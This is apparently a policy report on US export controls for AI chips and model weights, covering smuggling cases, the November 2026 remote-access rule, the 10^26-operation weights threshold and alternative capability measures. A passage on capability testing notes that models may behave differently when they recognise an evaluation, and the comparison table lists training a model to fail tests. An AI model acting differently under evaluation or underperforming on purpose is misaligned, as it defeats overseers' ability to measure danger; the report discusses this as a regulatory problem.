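Smugglers deal in chips that are clearly over the threshold, so they have to hide the buyer or the destination. The firmest evidence of this smuggling comes from criminal cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors said people in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. The case proves that smuggling happened on a substantial scale, but prosecutions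 don't show how much went undetected.

The allegations about Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, are much larger and remain unproven. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made $12 billion in deals and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Commerce Department investigators began looking at the company in 2024, and the case later moved to the Justice Department, according to *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026). No charges were public as of December 1, 2026.

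Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025, partly into possible false declarations about server purchases. It did not find enough evidence that Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, had committed a crime, though officials suspected she had played down her role. The Associated Press's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026) also reports the company's reply that its business is lawful and the claims lack "verifiable evidence".

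BIS responded to smuggling mainly by requiring licenses for more countries. In October 2023, a year after the first rule, it extended the requirement from China and Macau to several dozen countries, and to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries, wherever they operated. Singapore and Malaysia were not among the countries added. The January 2025 rule that listed model weights would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, but BIS never enforced it. Chips for Singapore and Malaysia therefore did not generally need a license until November 2026, roughly two years after the Megaspeed inquiry began.

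A license requirement still depends on honest paperwork, and an inspector may struggle to establish where a chip went after delivery. One proposed remedy is to have chips report their location. Representative Bill Foster has said Nvidia privately told him it could implement chip tracking, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026).

### Renting chips abroad

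A Chinese company could also rent the fastest chips in another country. It sent data and received results over the internet, and the chips never entered China. BIS had advised in January 2009 that providing computing power this way was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

In October 2023, BIS issued a rule that cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. The rule restricted the subsidiaries' purchases immediately but only asked for comments on the rental of computing power, including how a cloud provider could tell that a customer was developing a dangerous model. The H200 policy of January 2026 required export applicants to list remote users in China and seven other places,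 but only for the chips in their application. A general rule on rental did not come until November 2026, 37 months after BIS first raised the problem.

There is little public evidence on the scale of rental, partly because providers had no duty to report it. Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that Chinese AI firms were trying to rent Nvidia capacity abroad in the weeks before the new rule. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Under BIS's published position, renting out computing power was not in itself a violation. But Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether some earlier arrangements were legal.

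### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, regulates the rental of computing power by controlling the chips that data centers need. Sellers need a license if they know the chips will serve a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, including subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS reviews applications case by case.

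The threshold equals about 760 H200s. Running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, these chips would take about ten years to do the 10^26 operations used to train the largest models. Without a license, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to run models or train small ones, but not enough to train the largest ones in a practical amount of time.

Several provisions make the rule harder to avoid:

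- **Linked data centers count together** if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system.
- **Changes of use count.** A data center that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips needs a license once it passes the threshold, even if it was not involved in the original export.
- **Foreign-made servers count** if they contain covered American chips, however small the American share of their value.
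- **Existing services count.** Data centers that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. But a company could use the same chips to train a language model, so the operator has to know what its customers are running. Exporters of intrusion tools face the same difficulty under License Exception ACE, which also depends on the customer's use.

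Companies can also design around a threshold for data centers. Morrison Foerster has advised operators with several sites to check whether BIS would count the sites as linked, and to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Separation can be an honest way to comply, but a customer might also rent just under 12 million TPP from each of several unconnected operators, none of which could easily see the total.

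The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in those countries without a license if the exporter reports the sales. The rule formally removed the entry for model weights.

### What prompted the rule

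BIS's press release attributes the rule to the growth of cloud computing and does not mention Megaspeed. But the timing suggests that the Megaspeed scandal was a major reason for the rule. On November 12, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports about his relationship with Alice Huang raised national security concerns (Scripps News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns*, 2026). BIS filed the rule four days later. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal.

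Officials had been working on the idea for much longer. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported before the rule was published that it could help the department answer its critics. The scandal therefore probably determined when the rule came out, and perhaps how strict it was, but BIS had identified the problem three years earlier.

The rule's authorship is also unusual. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) The day before the filing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly questioned whether Nvidia had "a culture of compliance" with export controls.

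### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

Supporters of the controls can point to a large gap in computing power. Before the January 2026 policy, IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* forecast that, without exports to China or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. IFP estimated that unrestricted H200 sales would cut this advantage to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. IFP separately analyzed the B30A, a newer Nvidia chip that President Trump had declined to let China buy. It estimated an American advantage of 31 times without exports and less than 4 times with them.

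IFP argues that Chinese manufacturers cannot fill the gap soon, because Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, would produce far fewer chips than Chinese companies want, even at peak production. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck. The United States also controls this memory, under paragraph c of 3A090.

Chinese buyers have behaved as though good chips were scarce. At one point, H20 sales in China were growing by 50 percent a quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs in China sell surprisingly well*. Companies would have had little reason to buy a deliberately weakened chip if they could easily get better ones from smugglers or Huawei. The reported rush to rent Nvidia chips abroad in November 2026 suggests Chinese chips were still not a full substitute four years after the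 first rule.

Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. After the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American chips that Chinese buyers could no longer get. By late 2023, SemiAnalysis reported that several large Chinese cloud companies were buying Huawei's Ascend 910B, which it ranked between the A100 and the H100 in performance. A Chinese company that has adapted its software to Huawei's chips may not return to Nvidia even if the controls end.

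The two sides disagree mainly about what would have happened without the controls. If American sales reduced Chinese investment in chips, restricting them would have a long-term disadvantage. IFP replies that the Chinese government will support its own industry whatever the United States does, by requiring some buyers to use domestic chips. In that case, American chips would add to China's supply without displacing Chinese production. In August 2025, Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 soon after the United States had agreed to allow them, which supports IFP on this point.

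There is fairly good evidence that the controls made advanced chips scarcer in China, but weaker evidence that they slowed Chinese AI by a similar factor. IFP's figures are forecasts by an organization that argues for restrictions, and they compare only newly made chips, leaving out existing stocks and computing power rented abroad. Chinese developers can also use scarce chips more efficiently or train their models on the outputs of American models. The controls probably strengthened demand for Huawei's chips, but the reported rush to rent computing power suggests that those chips were not an adequate replacement for Nvidia's as of November 2026.

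## Writing an entry for model weights

In January 2025, BIS wrote entry 4E091 to cover the weights of certain AI models trained with 10^26 operations or more. It used the number of training operations because no figure comparable to the speed rating on a chip's data sheet shows how dangerous a file of weights is. An inspector with the file could count the weights but could not work out the number of operations, which only the developer's records show. By contrast, officials could test an encryption product's key length themselves.

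### Why BIS chose training compute

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that created the entry, explains why the bureau focused on weights. Developers often publish a model's architecture, or rivals can reconstruct it, but without trained weights the model produces nonsense. Anyone who has the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with, for example, a biological weapon.

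BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited research showing that, for a given architecture, models trained with more operations generally perform better. Developers also plan the number of operations before training starts, so they would usually know by then whether a model would exceed the threshold. BIS said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

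BIS's reasons for choosing 10^26 operations resemble the floor and ceiling that the Stanford studies used for computers. Models trained with fewer operations were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so BIS thought controlling them would be ineffective. It expected the next generation, trained with 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. It supported that expectation by citing agreement among government technical experts rather than test results.

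### How the operations were counted

The count included pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and all later training, such as fine-tuning for a particular task. It left out the work of collecting and preparing data. BIS gave a worked example for a simple model with N weights:

1. Each piece of training data passes forward through the model, which takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations.
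2. A backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight, takes another 4N.
3. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6ND operations.

For a language model, D is the number of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training a model with 1 trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold.

The formulas for computers and AI chips give more weight to operations on longer numbers, but 4E091 counted an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one. Chips generally do operations on shorter numbers faster, so two models with the same count could have needed very different amounts of chip time.

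BIS also anticipated distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer also had to count the operations that generated the data. If that "teacher" model was closed-weight, the developer had to count all the operations used to train it as well. Variants of one model counted as a single teacher, and no operation counted twice.

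This provision was strict as written but hard to apply. A company that distilled a competitor's closed model would rarely know how many operations the competitor had used. The provision also didn't apply to published data, so once someone had posted a closed model's outputs openly online, a developer could train on them without adding to its count.

### Models built on open ones

The entry did not cover published weights. In January 2025, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so this exclusion exempted no known model that the threshold would otherwise have covered.

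A company that fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result private has made a closed model. The entry excluded these models too, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations "defined in Note 2", whichever was higher. The two limits are equal at the threshold of 10^26 operations, 25 percent of which is 2.5 × 10^25. BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first limit as 2 × 10^25, which is probably an error.

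The reference to Note 2 is a more serious problem, because the entry has two notes with that number. One defines operations, which suggests that the limit is 25 percent of the operations used to train the model in question. The other concerns the number of operations needed to match the best open model. These readings could give different limits for the same model, so an exporter would have had to guess or ask BIS.

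### The comparison with the best open model

The second of these notes excluded some closed models even if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials would use a combination of widely used benchmark tests to identify the most capable published model, then estimate how many operations the most efficient published methods would need to train a model as capable. The entry did not cover closed models trained with fewer operations than that. An exporter could rely on BIS's guidance or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or could ask BIS to classify the model.

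BIS described this as an exclusion for closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the note compares the number of operations used in training, not how powerful the models are. Suppose that matching the best open model would take 3 × 10^26 operations with published methods. A company with better private methods might use 2.5 × 10^26 operations to train a much stronger model than the open one, and the note would exclude it. Another company might use 4 × 10^26 operations to train a weaker model than the open one, and that model would still need a license. The first case was realistic, since BIS wrote in the same rule that developers of closed models had private methods that got more out of the same computing power.

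The exclusion worked somewhat like the automatic index that the National Academies had recommended for supercomputers in 1991. As open models improved, the effective threshold for closed models could rise without a new rule. But to give exporters certainty, BIS specified that the threshold "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". BIS could lower it only by amending the entry.

### Who needed a license

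The entry required a license for every destination. BIS would presumptively deny applications for end users headquartered outside a list of 19 places: the United States, 12 European countries, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India were not on the list. BIS said it was this strict because a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model, and further copying would be difficult to stop.

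A new license exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), let companies headquartered in the listed places receive weights almost anywhere, but not in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. An American company could therefore store its model in its own data center in Brazil, but needed a license to send it to a Brazilian company.

To use the exception, the exporter had to make sure that the recipient met certain security conditions. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in an online collection of AI policy documents, lists conditions that include yearly outside audits, background checks on staff, and storage on devices that no other organization uses. The recipient also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. If a connection could leak the whole file within six months, it had to go through a narrow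 interface that the recipient had reviewed for security. For a 200-gigabyte file, this requirement covered any connection faster than about 13 kilobytes per second.

The entry's rules for employees were much looser. BIS waived the license requirement for deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the listed places, so an Indian engineer with a permanent job at an American AI company could work with the weights.

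BIS extended the entry to foreign models through a new foreign direct product rule, which treats a data center as a factory and its chips as "major components". If a French company trained a model with 10^26 operations in France on chips subject to the EAR, such as Nvidia's, the weights would be subject to the EAR too. The company could use License Exception AIA to send them to its own secure data center in Brazil but would need an American license to send them to a Brazilian customer. Fine-tuning the model on uncontrolled chips would not remove it from US jurisdiction.

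### Four imagined models

The table applies the entry to four closed models. It assumes that matching the best open model would take 9 × 10^25 operations, as many as its developer used.

| Model | Operations counted | Covered by 4E091? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large model trained from scratch | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes | It is over the threshold and no exclusion applies |
| The best open model, fine-tuned privately with 2 × 10^25 more operations | 1.1 × 10^26 | No | The extra training is under 2.5 × 10^25 |
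| A small model trained with 10^24 operations, 30 percent of them on unpublished outputs of the large model | About 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes | The teacher's training operations count |
| A model stronger than the large one, trained with 6 × 10^25 operations using better private methods | 6 × 10^25 | No | It is under the threshold |

The entry would cover the small distilled model even if it were much weaker than its teacher. If the teacher had been open-weight, the developer would have added only the operations that generated the data, and the small model would have been far under the threshold. The last model is the most capable of the four, but it would not need a license under 4E091 for any destination.

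### From adoption to rescission

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until May 15. In May, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The entry stayed in the published regulations for another 18 months. In its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the earlier rule and confirmed that it had never enforced that rule.

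As a result, 4E091 has no licensing record, so nobody can say how many companies would have applied for licenses, how long BIS would have taken to compare closed models with the best open one, or whether companies would have trained their models differently. Researchers can still test whether the threshold would have kept up with the technology.

### What 10^26 operations could do two years later

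Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of capability that took 10^26 training operations to reach in January 2025 would take 10^26 ÷ 6^t operations t years later.

The table also shows how long the training would take on about 760 H200s running at 40 percent of peak speed. A foreign data center can supply roughly that many H200s to Chinese companies without a license.

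| Date | Operations needed for the same capability | Training time on 760 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10^26 | About 10 years |
| January 2026 | 1.7 × 10^25 | About 21 months |
| January 2027 | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 3.5 months |

At this rate, the number of operations needed to reach a given capability halves every four and a half months. By January 2027, a developer using just under 10^26 operations could train a model as capable as one that would have taken 3.6 × 10^27 two years earlier. The limit on data centers, which BIS wrote in terms of chip performance, weakens in the same way.

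The calculation is rough because it treats an estimate of past progress as a steady rate and assumes that every developer has the best methods. A less skilled developer might need far more operations. But the threshold would have become outdated quickly even at half the estimated rate. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the same capability would need 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years, about a ninth of the original number.

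### The Claude models under the line

More direct evidence came in December 2026 from Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, a leading American developer that makes the Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used less than 10^26 operations. Many had used "considerably less", according to the passage quoted by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. backslashN adds that, according to a later clarification on Twitter, the figure includes training after pretraining.

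If the entry had been in force, most of Anthropic's new models would therefore probably have been outside it less than two years after BIS wrote it. But the count under the entry could have been higher than Kaplan's for any model that learned from a larger closed one, because the entry added the larger model's operations.

Kaplan did not say which models were above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models were above it, that Opus 5.5 probably was too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below it. If so, the threshold would still have covered Anthropic's largest models. Before Kaplan's statement, Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations. Kaplan wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. Outsiders evidently find it hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, and officials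 would have had the same difficulty without the developer's records.

### A threshold that has to fall

Officials had to raise computer thresholds because ordinary machines kept getting faster. When they left a threshold unchanged, it covered more and more harmless products, and exporters complained.

To keep controlling the same capability in model weights, officials have to lower the threshold. If they do nothing, more and more dangerous models fall outside the control. Industry lobbying helped officials notice outdated computer thresholds, but the companies that make these models would have no reason to complain that a threshold for weights was too high.

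Delays also matter more. Two of the computer thresholds agreed at Wassenaar took nine and 15 months to reach the American list. With a sixfold improvement each year, a threshold for weights would be too high by a factor of almost 4 after nine months and more than 9 after 15.

Lowering the threshold to 2.8 × 10^24 operations would cover the efficient new models but also many older and weaker ones, because training compute is a poor way to compare models from different years. Some of those models would already be abroad, and a new license requirement can't bring the files back. A rule could cover fewer of the weaker models by adjusting each count for the date of training, but officials would need to agree on a rate of progress that researchers can only estimate.

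Open models limit how long controlling a given capability makes sense. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. If that gap persists, a given level of cyber capability will be available to download about half a year after it first appears in a closed model. A government that does not control open models can then protect only a temporary lead. Its threshold would have to follow the leading models. The number might have to rise if developers were improving their models mainly through more computing power, or fall if they were doing so mainly through better methods.

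### Measuring capabilities directly

BIS could avoid the decay by controlling models that can do specified dangerous things. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a test in which novices try to complete a simulation of the main steps in a biological weapons attack, some with the model and some without, and researchers measure how much the model improves their success. Some AI companies already name in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards.

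A capability test measures the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but an exporter can't run it until the model exists, and a study with human participants takes time. The result also depends on how hard the testers try. A company that wanted to avoid a license would have little reason to look for the prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability.

A model might also behave differently because it recognizes the test, a problem that doesn't affect a chip's rated speed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware that they are being evaluated, according to a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

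Tests also become too easy as AI systems improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on which AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale 15 months later. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. A capability threshold doesn't become outdated as training methods improve, but someone has to keep writing tests that can detect the capability.

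### Combining many tests into one score

A composite index combines many benchmarks into a single score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes its statistical method, which places models and tests on the same scale of difficulty. The index can therefore estimate a model's score from only some of the tests, and it stays useful after models have mastered the easier ones.

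A composite index would suit a control list better than any single benchmark, but models near the threshold would be hard to classify. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4. If the threshold were 155, nobody could say with confidence whether the model was above it. Because a score can be estimated from a few tests, a company could also report only those on which its model did badly. BIS would need to specify the tests or have an independent party run them.

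Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so a one-point gain can mean a large improvement in one part of the scale and a small one in another. This matters less for a control list than for a forecast, because a license requirement depends only on whether a model is above or below a threshold. But unequal units make it harder to set the threshold and to predict how long it will last.

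### Pretraining loss

Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed it as a shared measure for AI developers. He wanted them to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. His proposal concerns the pace of development, not exports, but a control list entry could use the same measure.

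As developers learned to reach the same loss with fewer operations, a fixed threshold for training compute would become too high, but a fixed loss threshold wouldn't. A commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) therefore considered loss a much better measure than compute alone, but doubted that it was exactly the right one.

However, loss does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, shows how much this matters by giving scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses.

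| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored 12 points below o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A loss threshold would have treated them alike. Entry 4E091 counted reinforcement learning along with other training, so it was better designed than a loss threshold on this point.

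oaoage reports two other drawbacks that Kaplan saw in using loss as a limit. Developers could change the number through the design of the training or the format of the evaluation. A limit could also push them toward more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

Companies' loss figures are not comparable either, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token without making the model better. An export rule would need a standard text and a standard unit, such as loss per character, and officials would have to keep the text out of the training data.

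A loss threshold might also need frequent revision if officials wanted it to follow the leading models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on the same data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year. New models would have reached a threshold set 0.02 below the best model's loss in about 11 months at the old rate, but in only about seven weeks at the new one.

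### Company size and named models

The remaining options measure the company instead of the model. BIS could control the weights of any model from a company whose revenue or research spending exceeds a threshold. These figures change slowly, and auditors can check them. But the rule would also cover the many harmless models that large companies make, and it would miss a small company that distills a dangerous model or buys a copy. A company could also avoid the rule by moving its development work to a smaller, legally separate firm.

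A list of named models would be the clearest option for exporters, since they wouldn't need to calculate anything. BIS could add a name quickly, much as it can use an "is informed" letter to restrict a particular export. But it would have to know about a model before the developer sent it abroad, so developers would probably have to report new models in advance. BIS would also have to decide when a modified model was no longer the one on the list. It partly addressed this problem in 4E091's foreign direct product rule by covering models after fine-tuning or compression.

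The table compares the options.

| Parameter | Can the exporter determine it? | How a developer could get around it | How well it would keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, except for a competitor's closed model used as a teacher | Use better methods or train on published outputs | Needs lowering often to hold capability fixed |
| Measured capabilities | Only after testing the finished model | Test badly, or train the model to fail the test | Needs new tests as models master old ones |
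| Composite index | Yes, with an agreed set of tests | Choose tests the model does badly on | Needs new tests, but the scale can continue |
| Pretraining loss | Yes, with a standard text and unit | Rely more on later training | Misses gains from later training |
| Company size | Yes, from its accounts | Use a smaller, separate firm | Changes slowly, but says little about the model |
| Named models | Yes, by looking at the list | Modify the model until its status is unclear | Quick to revise once officials know of a model |

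### Compute as a first filter

Training compute still has an advantage over every direct measure of capability, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. The company and the government can then know in advance that a model may need attention. Compute is also easy to calculate and does not depend on how a model behaves in a test. Although Kaplan's figures weaken the case for the 10^26 threshold, he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

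These strengths make a count of operations better suited to a first filter than to a final decision. A rule could require developers to report and test any model trained with more than a fairly low number of operations, then require a license only if the tests found specified capabilities. Setting the number too low would make some developers run an unnecessary test, whereas under 4E091 it would have subjected harmless models to a worldwide license requirement. Officials could therefore keep the number well below what they thought the most dangerous models needed, and revise it less often.

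The filter would still miss some models. backslashN thought Anthropic's figures were very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, because dangerous models might soon need too little of it to stand out. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing power the most dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and the methods discovered in 2026 made training three times as efficient, an equally strong model would still need 10^26. Both of Nesov's numbers are guesses, but a filter set at a tenth of that, or 10^25 operations, would catch such a model. If efficiency then improved sixfold a year, the filter would catch new models of that strength for about another 15 months.

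## Deciding what to do about published code and published weights

Entry 4E091 covered only weights that a developer kept private, in line with the general rule that published information is outside the EAR. In the 1990s the government tried to keep controlling encryption programs even after they were published. It ended up investigating a programmer, defending three lawsuits and treating a printed book differently from a disk containing the same text.

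### PGP and the printed book

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and gave it away with its source code. A friend posted it on American bulletin boards and internet newsgroups, and people abroad soon had copies. Volunteers outside the United States did much of the work on the next major version and released it in 1992 from Europe and New Zealand. It used 128-bit keys when the limit for easy export was 40 bits.

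The Customs Service began investigating Zimmermann in 1993, and a federal grand jury in California heard evidence. Zimmermann had not sent PGP abroad, so the case depended on whether putting it where foreigners could copy it counted as an export. PGP kept spreading throughout the investigation. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges or explaining why, so no court ruled on the question.

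The rules did not restrict books. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. Zimmermann's company did the same in 1997 for version 5.0. It printed about 6,000 pages, with a check code on each line to catch scanning errors, and shipped them to Europe, where volunteers scanned them and rebuilt the program. Sending the same code on a disk would have required a license.

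### Three lawsuits over source code

In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that included source code for several ciphers. The department said that it did not control the book but that a disk with the same code was a munition. Karn challenged this distinction in court, and in March 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled against him. The judge assumed that the code was speech but upheld the control because it targeted what the code did, not any idea the code expressed. The appeals court sent the case back in January 1997, after control of encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department, and never ruled on the speech claim.

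Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a student at Berkeley, won a ruling against the Commerce Department's export rules in August 1997. A federal judge in California held that the rules were a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get government permission before speaking. The judge barred officials from enforcing them against anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish Snuffle, but suspended the order during the appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

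In May 1999 two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with Bernstein. They compared source code to a mathematician's equations, since programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, they said a lawful licensing system would have to make officials decide within a short, fixed time and let the speaker appeal quickly to a court, where the government would have to prove that suppression was necessary. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* reported that the decision invalidated the rules for all source code because Bernstein had challenged them as a whole.

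Bernstein's victory lasted less than five months. On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, before that panel had ruled. In 2003 the trial judge dismissed the rest of the case and told Bernstein to come back if the government made a concrete threat.

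Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. The Commerce Department said he could export a printed book chapter containing the code but would need a license for an electronic copy, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000). The trial judge held that source code was not expressive enough to count as protected speech. In April 2000 the appeals court reversed that decision, but it sent the case back because the rules had since changed. Linux Today's *Source Code is Protected under the First Amendment* quotes the chief judge as adding that national security can outweigh the interest in protected speech.

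*Junger* is the only one of the three cases that left a standing appellate ruling, and it binds only the federal courts in four states. The court held that the First Amendment covers source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules violated the amendment. The government changed the rules during all three cases, so no appeals court gave a lasting answer to that question. None of the rulings concerned a file that people cannot read, such as model weights.

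### What counts as published

Part 734 of the EAR excludes published technology and software from control, and treats them as published if the public can get them and freely pass them on. They can be published on an open website, in a library, through a subscription open to anyone or at a conference open to the interested public. A researcher can send a manuscript to a foreign journal without a license if the aim is to publish it. The exporter needs no approval to use the exclusion, which applies however useful the information would be to an adversary.

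Encryption source code still has special rules. A printed listing is outside the EAR, but an electronic copy is subject to them until its author has made it public and met any notice requirement. The 2000 rules required authors to send notice by email, but since 2021 this has applied only to programs that use non-standard cryptography. Once the electronic copy is outside the EAR, so is the program compiled from it. In practice, programmers around the world now share encryption software freely.

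In 2020, BIS made another exception to the exclusion for published material. Files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame stay under the EAR even after someone has posted them online. BIS could try to write a similar exception for weights, because a machine also uses a weights file directly, which makes it more like the gun file than like a textbook.

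An open-weight model generally counts as published if there is no restriction on sharing the file. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, lets anyone download and adapt its Kimi K3 model, but some companies that sell access to it on a large scale need a separate agreement. This requirement restricts a business use, not sharing the file, so K3 would probably still count as published. A model would not count as published if its license forbade users to share the file, or if the developer sent it only to selected researchers.

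Because of the exclusion, an American company that needed a license under 4E091 to send its weights to one customer in Brazil could have posted them for the whole world without one. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticized the entry for leaving most open development outside the control. But few companies had reason to post their weights just to avoid a license, because a company that sells access to its best model would lose much of its income by doing so.

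### Whether weights are speech

If BIS required a license to publish weights, a developer could sue under the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

One side treats weights as functional objects. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for machines. The *Bernstein* panel's reasoning supports this distinction because it relied on the fact that people read source code. Nobody could read the weights of Kimi K3, which take up about 1.56 terabytes and would fill roughly 600 million printed pages, about 100,000 times as many as PGP 5.0.

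The other side looks at what a model produces. Unlike an encryption program, which scrambles sentences, a language model writes them. A Lawfare article argues that American laws on language models regulate "pure speech" and should face the strictest constitutional test, though it excludes models built for tasks such as playing Go or predicting how proteins fold. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, similarly argues that most current proposals for regulating AI restrict content and would fail that test.

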